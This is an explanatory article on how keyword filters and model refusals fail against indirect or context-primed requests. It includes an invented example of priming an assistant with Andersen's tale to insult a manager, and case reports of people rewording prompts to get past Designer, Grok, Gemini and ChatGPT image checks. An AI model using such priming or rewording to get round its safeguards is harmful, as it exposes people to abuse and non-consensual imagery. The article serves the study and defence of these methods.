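# Jailbreaks through innocuous context and the limits of keyword filtering

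## How word filters and language models read text

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a language model to produce what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Some jailbreaks contain no offensive words. The user sets up a scene that an offensive answer would naturally continue, or mentions a person or story already associated with something offensive, and the model writes the offensive content.

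Developers have long relied on word filters to keep offensive text out of their products. A word filter (also called a keyword or lexical filter) is a program that blocks or flags text containing any of the words, phrases or character patterns on a list, called a blocklist. Word filters are cheap to run and easy to explain, but they can miss insults made entirely of ordinary words and can block harmless text that happens to contain the letters of an insult.

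Audiences also consider context when judging whether language is offensive. For Ofcom's *Public attitudes towards offensive language on television, radio and video-on-demand* (2026), the polling company Ipsos surveyed 4,289 UK adults and held 24 focus groups and 10 in-depth interviews on behalf of the British broadcasting regulator. Participants weighed what was broadcast, how, who was saying it and why. A word filter processes only the words, without information about the speaker or the purpose. The research did not cover chatbots, and it partly supports word lists, since participants regarded certain terms for race, nationality or ethnicity as harmful at any hour of broadcast.

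### Next words and refusals

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It estimates P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁), the probability of token number t given all the tokens before it. The software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete.

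Those earlier words are the context, which is all the text a model has available when it writes the next word. In a chat product, the context usually includes the developer's instructions, the user's earlier messages, the model's earlier answers and the latest message. When the context changes, so do the probabilities of possible next words. After a paragraph on cricket, "the pitch was" will probably continue with "dry" or "flat", but after a paragraph on a sales meeting, "persuasive" is more likely. Priming means placing earlier text that makes a certain kind of continuation more likely. It is not improper in itself, and people do it whenever they paste in three old letters before asking a model for a fourth.

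A model trained only to continue text will continue abusive text as readily as any other. Developers therefore add safety training, which teaches a model to decline or redirect certain requests. They commonly train the model on sample requests paired with suitable answers. People or other models then compare alternative answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely.

A language model generates a refusal the same way it generates any other answer. Training makes a sentence such as "I can't help with that" the probable continuation after certain kinds of request, without using a list of forbidden words. Refusals are therefore much more flexible than a word filter, since a model can decline a request whose wording never appeared in its training. A refusal also depends on the context, much of which the user writes.

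### Where the checks sit

A product built on a model can check text before the model runs, rely on the model to refuse, and check the answer before the user gets it. Amazon Web Services' *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes the input and output checks in Bedrock, the company's service for supplying language models to other businesses. Bedrock tests the user's input against every policy the customer has switched on, in parallel to save time. If the input breaches a policy, the user receives a preset message and Bedrock discards the model's run. If the input passes, the model writes its answer, which may be a refusal. Bedrock then tests that answer and passes it on unchanged, masks sensitive information in it, or replaces it with the preset message.

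Microsoft has similar checks in its Foundry service. It is previewing two more for agents, which are models that can operate other software. One checks what the agent proposes to send to a tool, and the other checks what the tool sends back. Output checks are less effective when a product shows the answer while the model is still writing it. In that mode, Microsoft releases each segment as soon as it is complete and stops when the filter detects something, but the user may already have read the beginning.

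Developers largely decide how much text a check covers. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that a conversational application might need to test only the user's input, without the conversation history. AWS's *Concepts* describes an interface that accepts either a single message or a sequence of turns.

Besides word filters, Bedrock has content filters, which sort text into categories such as hate, insults and violence. These are semantic classifiers, trained models that label text by its meaning rather than by the words it contains.

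### The word filter step by step

Take the message "Greetings from SCUNTHORPE!" and a blocklist of English swear words.

1. The program normalises the text. It turns capitals into small letters, strips punctuation and, in more elaborate versions, undoes common disguises such as a zero for the letter o. The message becomes "greetings from scunthorpe".
2. It splits the result into units, usually words. Here there are three.
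3. It compares the text with every entry on the blocklist.
4. If it finds a match, it blocks the message, replaces the matching word, or lets the message through and records the match.

Word filter products differ mainly in their settings. *Denied words*, a help page for a chatbot platform, describes a filter that ignores case and punctuation and never counts partial matches. TrueFoundry's *Word Filtering* describes a filter that lets the customer choose whether case matters, whether matches inside longer words count, and what text replaces a match. By default, this filter ignores case and matches only whole words.

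As a formula, with x for the text, n(x) for the text after normalisation and L for the blocklist:

flag(x) = 1 if at least one w in L occurs in n(x), and 0 otherwise.

A word filter's result depends only on the text it checks, so the same sentence gets the same result whoever writes it and whatever came before. Adding words to a flagged text cannot clear it. If the filter flags a slur, it also flags a teacher's note that quotes the slur to explain why pupils should not use it.

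The large cloud companies still offer word filters in 2026. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes a ready-made profanity list, which the company keeps updating, and a custom list of up to 10,000 entries of at most three words each. The service looks for exact matches in both prompts and answers, and customers can choose whether it blocks a match or only reports it. Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, allows 10,000 terms of up to 128 characters each across all of a customer's blocklists. It also accepts regular expressions, which describe patterns of characters, and supplies an English profanity list.

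Neither company presents the word filter as its main defence against offensive content. Microsoft tells customers that its default classifiers are sufficient for most moderation needs and that blocklists are for items specific to their own case. AWS suggests listing competitors' names, which suits exact matching because the customer can list every relevant name in advance. It is harder to list offensive content this way. Microsoft demonstrates its filter by putting "bleed" on a blocklist and testing it on the sentence "I want to beat you till you bleed", which the filter matches. The filter would also match a patient's question about why gums bleed, and it would miss the threat if the sentence ended at "beat you".

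### The Scunthorpe problem

Whoever sets up the comparison in step 3 has to decide what counts as an occurrence. If a match inside a longer word counts, "scunthorpe" fails the check because its second to fifth letters spell a vulgar word.

*What Made Scunthorpe Famous* (Smith, 2016) recounts that when the internet provider AOL entered the British market in 1996, residents of the English town could not sign up. Customer support told one of them that the town had a different name for AOL's purposes. A spokeswoman told the local paper that AOL had renamed it "in order not to cause offense" while technicians worked on removing the block. Programmers have called this kind of error the Scunthorpe problem ever since. *Taboo toponymy*, a post on the linguists' blog Language Log, attributes the error to substring search, which finds banned strings even inside longer words. The post also quotes a reader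 at Nipissing University in Canada who could not enter the university's domain name on some websites.

Girdwood (2026), in *Why Chaosium changed Shub-Niggurath to Shub-Gorath for Old Ones Origins*, reports that the games publisher Chaosium renamed a deity from the Cthulhu horror stories and gave algorithmic filters and players' comfort as its reasons. The publisher's account of its own decision is evidence that companies still plan around such filters, but it is little help in estimating how many filters would have blocked the old name.

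A filter that matches only whole words avoids the Scunthorpe error but misses a swear word that the writer has run together with another word. It also doesn't help when a listed word appears in an innocent sense. In 2006 a mail filter blocked a Manchester resident's complaints to the council about a planning application because they contained the word "erection". Administrators can keep a list of exceptions, as the New Zealand town of Whakatāne did for its own name after a filter on the town's free wireless network blocked it, but somebody has to notice each error first. Players of AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that runs on a language model, had similar problems in 2021.

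### An insult with no listed word

Wrongly blocked people complain. When a filter lets an insult through, often nothing visible happens, so an invented example is useful here.

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant, configures it to refuse insults about colleagues, and puts a word filter on both input and output. An employee tells the assistant the story of "The Emperor's New Clothes", Hans Christian Andersen's 1837 tale. Two swindlers sell a vain emperor cloth that they claim is invisible to anyone unfit for his post. The officials praise it, the emperor parades in it, and a child calls out that he has nothing on. After some friendly talk about the story, the employee asks the assistant to describe the head of department as the emperor. The assistant writes that the manager came to the quarterly meeting with a magnificent new strategy, that everyone admired its fine detail, and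 that the intern asked where it was.

Anyone who has followed the conversation understands the messages to mean that the manager is vain and incompetent and that the staff are too frightened to say so. The formula gives every message a score of 0 because no blocklist includes "magnificent", "admired" or "fine". If the list did include "naked" or "stupid", which appear in many English versions of the tale, the filter might well block the fairy tale while still allowing the messages that insult the manager.

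The retelling primes the model. With the story in the context, an answer that borrows its plot and irony becomes more probable. The emperor is a loaded reference, which is a mention of a person, event, story or phrase that carries an offensive meaning although its words are harmless. The model and the reader then both use analogical transfer, which means treating two things as alike and applying information about one to the other, so they attribute the emperor's vanity to the manager. The offence builds up over several turns. The assistant's last answer does not mention an emperor, and it reads as an odd office scene unless the reader has seen the earlier messages that make it an insult.

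These effects usually occur together, but a tester can separate them by changing one thing at a time. If the tester drops the retelling and keeps the request, any insult must come from the loaded reference. The reference alone will probably be enough, because Andersen's story is so famous that a model's training text is likely to contain many versions of it. If the tester replaces his story with a newly invented one about a foolish king, the model has the priming but no ready-made reference. Putting the retelling and the request into a single message removes the build-up over turns while keeping the user's words the same.

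The example also shows why the settings for conversation history matter. If a check receives only the final answer, it has little information beyond the office scene, however well it handles meaning. A semantic classifier that receives the whole conversation at least has the information it needs. Many people would say a company should not stop its staff from making this sort of joke, but that is a separate question.

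### Counting the errors

A false positive is harmless text that a filter flags. A false negative, or miss, is policy-breaking text that the filter lets through. Counts of these errors go into two ratios used to compare filters. Precision is the share of flagged messages that break the policy, and recall is the share of policy-breaking messages that the filter flags.

Suppose a filter checks 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 are abusive. It catches 90% of the abusive messages and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

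| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. Precision is 900 out of 10,890, or about 8%. About eleven in twelve flagged messages are harmless, even though the filter flags only one in a hundred harmless messages.

The reason is the base rate, the share of all messages that are abusive, which here is one in a thousand. Harmless messages are so common that the 1% the filter wrongly flags far outnumber the 90% of abusive messages it catches. To raise precision to one half with the same recall, the filter would have to misfire on about 0.09% of harmless messages, about one eleventh of its current rate. On a test set where half the messages are abusive, the same filter with the same error rates would reach a precision of about 99%, so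 a precision figure means little unless the reader knows what share of the test messages were abusive.

Whether it is worse to block harmless text or let harmful text through depends on the product. In 2004 Google's SafeSearch, an optional filter for search results, was blocking the Sussex Archaeological Society because its name contains "sex". Smith records that Matt Cutts of Google defended the policy to the news site CNET, saying the company wanted the best balance between "precision, recall and safety". Cutts added that most people who opted in were content with a cautious filter. But people who email a council have not opted in to the filter that makes their message disappear.

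Customers can measure some of this before they block anyone. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* recommends first using a detect mode, in which the guardrail reports what it finds but takes no action, to study false positives and negatives. Customers can find the false positives in these reports, but to find the misses, somebody has to go through the messages the guardrail let through. In the example above, that means looking for 100 abusive messages among 989,110, about one in 10,000. A reviewer would also need the earlier turns to recognise a message like the scene in the quarterly meeting.

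## Case reports of word filters in deployed products

A company's reviewers can search its logs for misses, but outsiders rarely can, so most public knowledge of how filters behave in working products comes from case reports, accounts of single incidents by users, journalists, researchers or the companies themselves. A good case report can establish that a product blocked a certain harmless phrase or produced a certain kind of picture, but it is usually weaker evidence of the cause. Companies seldom publish how their checks work, so outsiders have to infer the mechanism from which inputs passed and which failed.

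Three of the five incidents below involve image generators, which turn a written description into a picture. A developer can run a word filter on the description, as with a chat message, but the filter can't examine the picture. An offensive image generated from harmless words will therefore reach the user unless another safeguard blocks it.

### AI Dungeon, 2021

In AI Dungeon, the player types an action and a language model writes what happens next. Latitude launched the game in December 2019 and moved it to GPT-3, a more powerful model from OpenAI, in July 2020. According to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), OpenAI required most customers, but not Latitude, to use its filters against profanity, hate speech and sexual content.

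Latitude had its own word filter, a "safe mode" that removed the model's suggestions if they contained certain words. Players could switch it off. Wired reports that some players noticed the setting improved the game's erotic writing, because the model used more analogies and euphemisms. The evidence for this is players' impressions of the prose, without any count. The way a model continues a story would explain the effect. The filter discarded continuations that contained listed words, but the earlier text still made a sexual continuation likely, so the suggestions that survived were the indirect ones. Latitude also tested a filter that replaced the word "rape" with "respect", which players saw for a time in 2020 before the company dropped it.

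In April 2021 a new monitoring system at OpenAI revealed that some players of Latitude's game AI Dungeon were typing words that led the game to write stories depicting the sexual exploitation of children. OpenAI asked Latitude to act immediately. According to Latitude's later account, *OpenAI and Filters*, the company could either build its own filters very quickly or adopt OpenAI's, which did not allow the sex and fantasy violence common in adventure games. Latitude feared that OpenAI would shut the game down, and it launched what it now calls a "rushed filtering solution".

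The Utah Business article *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content* dates the first test to 26 April and Latitude's public explanation to the next day. Until then, the only explanation players had was an error message that the AI did not know what to say.

The best-known false positive was the phrase "8-year-old laptop". Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* reported others. One player's story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle triggered the filter just after a swear word. In the same player's story about a mother, the filter blocked scenes as ordinary as hugging the children goodbye before work. Nick Walton, Latitude's chief executive, told Vice that these flags were errors. The filter also missed passages it should have flagged, and some players posted screenshots of them.

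A pattern that matches a low number followed by "year-old" would explain the laptop complaint, and a list containing words for children would explain the blocked goodbyes. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* calls the system a blocklist and mentions keyword searches. Latitude was vaguer at the time, referring to an automated system and to reviewing flagged stories to improve "the model". This sounds more like a trained classifier, although a badly trained classifier can also react to single words. It is therefore only an inference that the April filter was a word filter. There is firmer evidence that safe mode was one, since Wired describes it as working on particular words.

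The first version of the new system also banned players automatically, some of them wrongly. This was partly because the game's model could write forbidden content into a story, and the system could then ban the player for it. Latitude had fine-tuned the model, or trained it further on a smaller collection of texts, and players found unsafe material in that collection. Latitude removed the material and trained a new model, but then found that OpenAI's underlying model had unsafe data in it too.

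Players were also angry that staff might read their private stories, and the game's rating in Google's app store, once as high as 4.8, fell to 2.6. A security flaw had also exposed the stories. The player who found it analysed 188,000 adventures and reported that 31% contained words suggesting sexually explicit content. Like a word filter, this method counts stories that used a listed word innocently and misses sexual stories that relied on euphemism, which safe mode was apparently encouraging.

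In August 2021, Latitude stopped having staff read private stories and announced a new arrangement with OpenAI (announcement quoted in Techdirt). When a player's input triggered OpenAI's filter, the game would pass the request to Latitude's own models instead of stopping. Latitude also promised fewer incorrect flags, but much of the improvement came from making each one less disruptive, since a wrongly flagged player now got slower responses instead of a blocked story.

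AI Dungeon's later policy, *How does content moderation work?*, states that private single-player stories never lead to flags, suspensions or bans. A filter still checks what the model writes. The software generates several possible responses to each input, and if one fails the filter, the player gets another. Players see an error message only when the model cannot produce an acceptable response, so most false positives go unnoticed.

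Latitude has also withdrawn Banned Words, a feature that let players list words they did not want in their stories. It used logit bias, which lowers the probability of chosen tokens as the model writes. AI Dungeon's *What happened to Banned Words?* explains that the feature disappointed players because it acted on tokens, not whole words. A ban on "car" could also suppress "cartoon" and "scar", a token-level version of the Scunthorpe problem, while "Car" with a capital and a space might be a different token and still appear. Latitude now recommends written instructions that describe what players want, because an instruction not to mention something can keep the model returning to it.

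### Microsoft Designer, January 2024

In late January 2024, sexual AI-generated images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X. Gizmodo reported that one stayed online for 17 hours and received 45 million views before X banned the account that had posted it. The news site 404 Media traced the images to a Telegram group. It first reported, as quoted in Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning*, that the same images had appeared in the group a day earlier and that members used at least one free Microsoft image generator (Designer).

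Designer blocked openly sexual requests, but descriptions without sexual terms could still produce sexual images of celebrities. The network analysis company Graphika found that users of the forum 4chan had for weeks held daily competitions to find words and phrases that would get past the filters of popular image generators, including Designer and OpenAI's DALL-E, according to Bloomberg Law's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says* (2024). Such contests put a filter at a disadvantage because each participant can fail many times without penalty, and anyone who succeeds can share the wording with the others.

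404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* reports a Microsoft spokesperson's statement that the company was investigating, that its code of conduct forbids using its tools for adult or non-consensual intimate content, and that people who repeatedly tried to break the rules might lose access. The spokesperson mentioned "content filtering, operational monitoring and abuse detection" but did not explain which had failed. Microsoft then added protections to Designer. Outsiders could see that the result depended on the wording, but this would be true of both a word filter and a semantic classifier with gaps in its training, so it is an inference that Designer used a word filter in January 2024.

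Better evidence comes from March, when Microsoft changed the image generator in its Copilot assistant. Shane Jones, a Microsoft employee, had complained to the company's board and to the US Federal Trade Commission that Copilot could produce violent and sexualised pictures. The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024) cites a CNBC report that Copilot then blocked prompts such as "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty". Windows Central's *Microsoft censors Copilot following employee whistleblowing* reports that Copilot refused a request for a picture of a pro-choice person and gave "some words that may be automatically blocked" as the likely reason. This message strongly suggests that Copilot used a word filter.

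None of the blocked phrases is offensive. "Pro choice" is the usual name for one side of the American abortion debate, and the generator had reportedly produced disturbing pictures in response to it. The disturbing content came from what the model associated with the phrase. Blocking the phrase prevents that result, but it also turns away anyone who wants an ordinary picture for an article about abortion law, and it does nothing about similar associations with phrases that nobody has reported yet. The Decoder noted that after the change Copilot could still produce violent scenes of car crashes.

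### ChatGPT's blocked names, late 2024

In late November 2024, people found that ChatGPT would not write the name David Mayer. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* describes tests in which the names of two American law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, had the same effect. If a prompt contained one of these names, even in the middle of a conversation, ChatGPT gave an error message and ended the chat. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) listed three more names that users had found. It attributed the behaviour to a hard-coded filter that stops the model's output before it reaches the user.

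Of the five incidents, this one gives the best evidence of a word filter in the main product under discussion. The names blocked the chat in any context, as a fixed list would. 404 Media reports that the chat also ended when a user typed "David Mayer" backwards and asked ChatGPT to read it from right to left. The name was absent from the input but would have appeared in the answer, which suggests that the filter checked the output. Ars Technica found that the names caused no problem in OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to access its models, so the block was in the ChatGPT product and not in the underlying model.

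OpenAI came close to confirming this. It told The Guardian that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" the name David Mayer and kept it out of ChatGPT's responses. By 3 December OpenAI had lifted that block, but chats still ended when any of the other five names came up. It did not answer Ars Technica's questions about those names.

The reason for the list is less certain. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had been the whistleblower. OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements, and Ars Technica first noticed the block on Hood's name a few months later. ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment scandal about Turley and cited a newspaper article that did not exist. Ars Technica concluded that the other names were probably on the list because of similar complaints. But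 Turley told 404 Media that OpenAI had never contacted him, and neither outlet found an obvious reason for blocking Zittrain. ChatGPT could also still mention Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation.

Names should suit exact matching better than insults do, for the same reason that AWS suggests listing competitors' names. But filtering names still produced false positives in ChatGPT, because many people can share a name. Ars Technica pointed out that a teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort the class list. A filter that matches only the name would also miss a false story that identified its subject only as the mayor of a certain town.

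The block also gave strangers a way to interrupt other people's chats. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, showed that an image containing the name in barely legible print would stop ChatGPT when a user asked about the image, and the user might not know why. Ars Technica suggested, without testing it, that a website owner could likewise prevent ChatGPT from processing a page by putting a listed name on it. Unlike in the other incidents, where people tried to keep text from triggering a filter, somebody here could benefit from triggering it. A fixed list makes this easy because one known entry works every time.

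### Grok, 2026

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts in public on X and is also available through its own website and app. Around the turn of 2026, users had it edit photographs of women, and in some cases children, to make them appear undressed or in very little clothing. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that simple, direct requests were enough at that stage.

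xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. On 14 January X announced "technological measures" to prevent the Grok account from editing images of real people into revealing clothing, and said these applied to subscribers as well. It also announced that it would block users from generating such pictures of real people in places where they are illegal. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and California had opened investigations.

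AI Forensics, a non-profit organisation in Paris, measured the output before and after. Its first sample contained about 20,000 images that Grok had generated on X between 25 December and 1 January. Around half showed people in minimal attire, mostly women, and 2% showed people who appeared to be minors. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share showing people in minimal attire was below 10% on 13 and 14 January.

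AI Forensics reasonably took the fall as a sign that X had introduced some safeguards, but it is hard to attribute the fall to the measures X announced on the 14th, because at least part of the second sample dates from the day before. X may have switched the measures on before announcing them, or the subscriber limit may have caused much of the fall. Some users may also have stopped asking once regulators were paying attention. The figures cover pictures, not requests, so it is impossible to tell from them whether the system refused more often or people asked less often.

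They also apply only to X. On Grok's website and app, AI Forensics and the magazine Wired found that users could generate much more explicit material, including full nudity and sexual acts. On 19 January AI Forensics was still finding images of people it suspected were minors, and it reported the images to French regulators. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that explicit AI-generated content was still on the platform. That finding is about hosting, and the content could have been generated much earlier.

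The Verge tested the restricted version soon after the announcement. According to Quartz's summary, Grok might refuse a request that named the garment but sometimes complied when the tester described similar clothing in other words. A blocklist of garment names would produce this pattern, but so would safety training that covered the most common requests and generalised poorly to the rest. X has not described its measures in enough detail to tell which explanation is right, so the results are only weak evidence of a word filter.

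Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026) summarises an experiment, reported by The Guardian on 1 October, in which the newspaper's journalists asked chatbots to remove the headscarf from an AI-generated image of a woman. ChatGPT and Grok did so. Google's Gemini at first refused, saying it could not digitally alter a person's appearance without consent, but it produced a picture of the woman without the headscarf when the request described a general look and did not mention the headscarf. The reason Gemini gave for refusing applied equally to the second request, so the refusal looks more like trained behaviour than a match on a keyword list. If so, rewording can also defeat checks that do not use a list, and a reworded request's success is weak evidence of what kind of check it passed.

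### Mindgard's reports, June and July 2026

In June and July 2026, the AI security company Mindgard reported that first ChatGPT and then Grok would create violent and sexual images in response to a prompt that never explicitly requested them. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* describes how Mindgard's researchers used a simple prompt to get pictures of nude women and bloody body parts from Grok. Axios saw a video of the method still working the weekend before publication. Mindgard found ChatGPT's pictures more realistic than Grok's, which looked more stylised. SpaceXAI, the company now responsible for Grok, did not reply to Axios. Its terms of service warn users that suggestive input or certain features may lead to sexual or violent responses.

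Axios then tried the prompt itself, and Grok refused repeatedly. Mindgard's explanation was that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. The two results are compatible if the prompt works only some of the time. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, a journalist who tries ten times has about a 60% chance of seeing only refusals, while a researcher who tries fifty times has about a 92% chance of at least one success. Both would be describing the same system accurately. SpaceXAI may also have blocked the prompt between the two tests, or Axios's account or settings may have differed from Mindgard's. Without the number of attempts on each side, nobody can tell which explanation is right. Mindgard sells security testing, so it has a commercial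 interest in such findings.

A word filter would have little to match in a prompt that does not mention sex or violence, but there is no evidence that either company relied on one. OpenAI had described ChatGPT's image checks on 21 April, some weeks before Mindgard's first report. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), classifiers check the written request before the generator runs. A second model, trained to reason about OpenAI's content policies, then checks the finished picture and everything that goes into the generator. OpenAI does not mention a word list.

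OpenAI tested these checks with prompts it had designed to produce forbidden images. It used an automated grader to identify which of the resulting images broke the policy, then counted how many of those each check would have caught. It did this for the standard (instant) mode and for a "thinking" mode, in which the system reasons about the request before generating an image.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
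|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the policy | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by the check on the request | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by the check on the image | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by at least one of them | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

In both modes, the check on the image caught more than the check on the request. This is expected when the request is indirect, because nudity is visible in the image however the user asked for it. In thinking mode, the check on the request missed more than half of the forbidden images. OpenAI explains that this mode often turns a bad request into a safe image. The few forbidden images that remain may therefore come from the requests that are hardest to recognise.

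These numbers make Mindgard's report about ChatGPT credible but do not confirm it. Even with both checks in place, 27 forbidden images in the first test and 58 in the second would have reached the user. OpenAI's prompts were deliberately difficult, so the percentages do not apply to ordinary use, and they do not show how the system would have handled Mindgard's prompt.

OpenAI released a new version of the generator in September. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes a new check that considers an uploaded picture together with the requested change to recognise malicious edits. This is a step towards judging context, since a request to change someone's clothes can be harmless for a drawing but abusive for a photograph of a colleague. On a fixed set of difficult prompts, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two new models, showed a forbidden image in 1.09% of cases, compared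 with 1.64% for the April version. For sexual content, the figures were 0.52% and 2.07%. OpenAI notes that none of these differences was statistically significant, so it is not clear that the new version shows fewer forbidden images. The system card does not mention Mindgard.

### What case reports leave out

None of the five incidents gives an error rate for a word filter, because the number of inputs each filter checked is not public. According to Wired, AI Dungeon had more than 20,000 players a day in 2021. If 20,000 players each typed 50 harmless actions, and a filter wrongly flagged 1,000 of those million actions, its false positive rate would be 0.1%, but the forum could still receive many complaints. The forum might look much the same if the rate were ten times higher. Measuring the error rate requires running the filter on texts that people have already labelled as harmful or harmless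 and counting its errors.

Even when an incident is well documented, its cause is hard to establish from outside. An outsider can rule out some explanations by repeating one request many times and in different conversations. An exact-match filter treats identical inputs alike, so if a request passes only sometimes, the refusals must have come from a different kind of check, or from a check on the answer, which varies between attempts. The journalists in these incidents mostly tried a few wordings and published quickly. Companies also change their systems while people are testing them, as OpenAI did with the name David Mayer. When a product has several checks, the user sees a single refusal and may not know which check caused it.

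The incidents that become public are also unrepresentative. AI Dungeon's players had a forum and a reason to complain, the Swift images had millions of viewers, and Mindgard was looking for failures to publish. Failed attempts seldom make the news, so published tests tend to overstate how easily people get past a filter. But some filter failures also go unreported, because someone who asks a chatbot for an insulting joke and gets it has no reason to complain. This underreporting matters especially for offensive text. Apart from the players' remarks about safe mode, the misses in these reports are mostly pictures, which are easy to recognise as offensive without knowing the conversation that led to them.

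## Tests of word lists on indirect and harmless language

A filter's measured error rate depends largely on which labelled texts researchers use to test it. A word filter does well on abusive tweets full of swearing and badly on veiled insults, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing where the texts came from.

Most public test sets cover hate speech, meaning abuse aimed at people because of a characteristic such as race, religion or disability. These sets do not cover other offensive language, such as a joke that insults a manager by casting him or her as the emperor in Andersen's "The Emperor's New Clothes".

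### Hateful text without a listed word

In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote short English sentences for 29 tests, drawing partly on interviews with 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen tests consist of hateful sentences, such as threats or insults containing a slur. The other eleven consist of harmless sentences that resemble them, such as those that quote an insult to object to it. Five annotators checked every sentence. The researchers dropped the sentences on which the annotators disagreed too much, and all others built from the same templates, which left 3,728.

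The tests covered four systems. Two were versions of BERT, a small language model, each fine-tuned on a different collection of labelled tweets. The other two were commercial products: Perspective, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores text for toxicity, and SiftNinja, from the moderation company Two Hat. The table gives the percentage of sentences each system judged correctly.

| Test sentences | Number | BERT, first collection | BERT, second collection | Perspective | SiftNinja |
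|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hateful | 2,563 | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| Implicit derogation | 140 | 71.4 | 61.4 | 85.0 | 0.0 |
| Hate with a slur | 144 | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| All harmless | 1,165 | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |
| Slurs reclaimed by the group itself | 81 | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Harmless swearing | 100 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Objections that quote hate | 173 | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |

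The researchers did not test a word filter, so this is an estimate of how one would perform. A blocklist of every slur and swear word in the test set would catch the 144 hateful sentences with slurs and another 140 with swearing, about 11% of all the hateful sentences, plus some disguised spellings if it normalised the text well. It would also flag the 81 sentences with reclaimed slurs, the 30 with innocent words spelled like slurs, and the 100 with harmless swearing, together about 18% of the harmless sentences. On this test set, a harmless sentence would be more likely to trigger the filter than a hateful one. The estimate assumes that few of the other sentences contain listed words, and real traffic has a very different mix of sentences.

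SiftNinja's results look somewhat like those of a word list, though the scores alone are not enough to determine how the product worked. It caught half of the hateful sentences with slurs but very few other hateful sentences, and it wrongly flagged about four in five reclaimed slurs.

Perspective's 85% on implicit derogation is less impressive than it sounds, because these sentences still name the group and put it next to a phrase such as "belong in a zoo". Perspective also flagged 46% of the sentences that said something kind about a group, and 96% of those that negated a hateful statement, for example by saying that nobody in the group deserves to die.

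For *Latent Hatred* (2021), ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues collected tweets from the accounts of American hate groups to find implicit hate, which disparages a group through irony, stereotypes or coded phrases (dogwhistles). They first removed tweets that an existing classifier labelled offensive, then any that contained an entry from either of two public lists of swear words and hateful terms. Of the remaining tweets, paid annotators labelled 13,291 as not hateful, 4,909 as implicit hate and 933 as explicit hate.

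A word filter using the same two lists would miss all 5,842 hateful tweets. This follows from how the tweets were selected, so it doesn't show how much hate on Twitter was implicit. The 933 explicit tweets are more informative because annotators judged them openly hateful even though none contained a word from either list.

Earlier collections had the opposite bias because researchers had often found the tweets by searching for offensive terms. In the two collections behind the BERT models above, 69.8% and 73.9% of the hateful tweets contained swearing, compared with 3.2% in the collection by ElSherief and colleagues, so a word filter would have appeared far more effective on the older collections.

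*ToxiGen* (2022) describes a much larger collection of more than 274,000 sentences about 13 minority groups. A language model wrote the sentences, balanced between toxic and benign for each group. In a check, human readers mistook 90.5% of the machine-written examples for human writing. The toxic sentences are mostly implicit, so the collection has become a standard test for filters that may depend on slurs.

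### Filters and language models since 2025

*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) used both collections to test AutoMod, the chat filter that the live-streaming site Twitch offers its streamers. AutoMod uses machine learning, and the researchers inferred that Twitch also runs a blocklist ahead of it. They sent more than 107,000 labelled comments to private channels, with AutoMod on its strictest setting.

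AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful comments. Its recall was 41% on sentences that trained annotators wrote to fool classifiers and 19% on social media posts that every annotator judged offensive. On the two collections of implicit hate, its recall was only 7% for ToxiGen and 6% for the hate groups' tweets. Language models given only an instruction containing Twitch's written guidelines did better.

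To find out why, the researchers took 110 offensive posts that AutoMod had missed, checked that they contained no slurs, and replaced the neutral name of each group with a slur for the same group. AutoMod flagged all 110. Because only the names had changed, this is strong evidence that the slurs triggered the flags. It also shows that a product can use machine learning and still behave much like a word filter.

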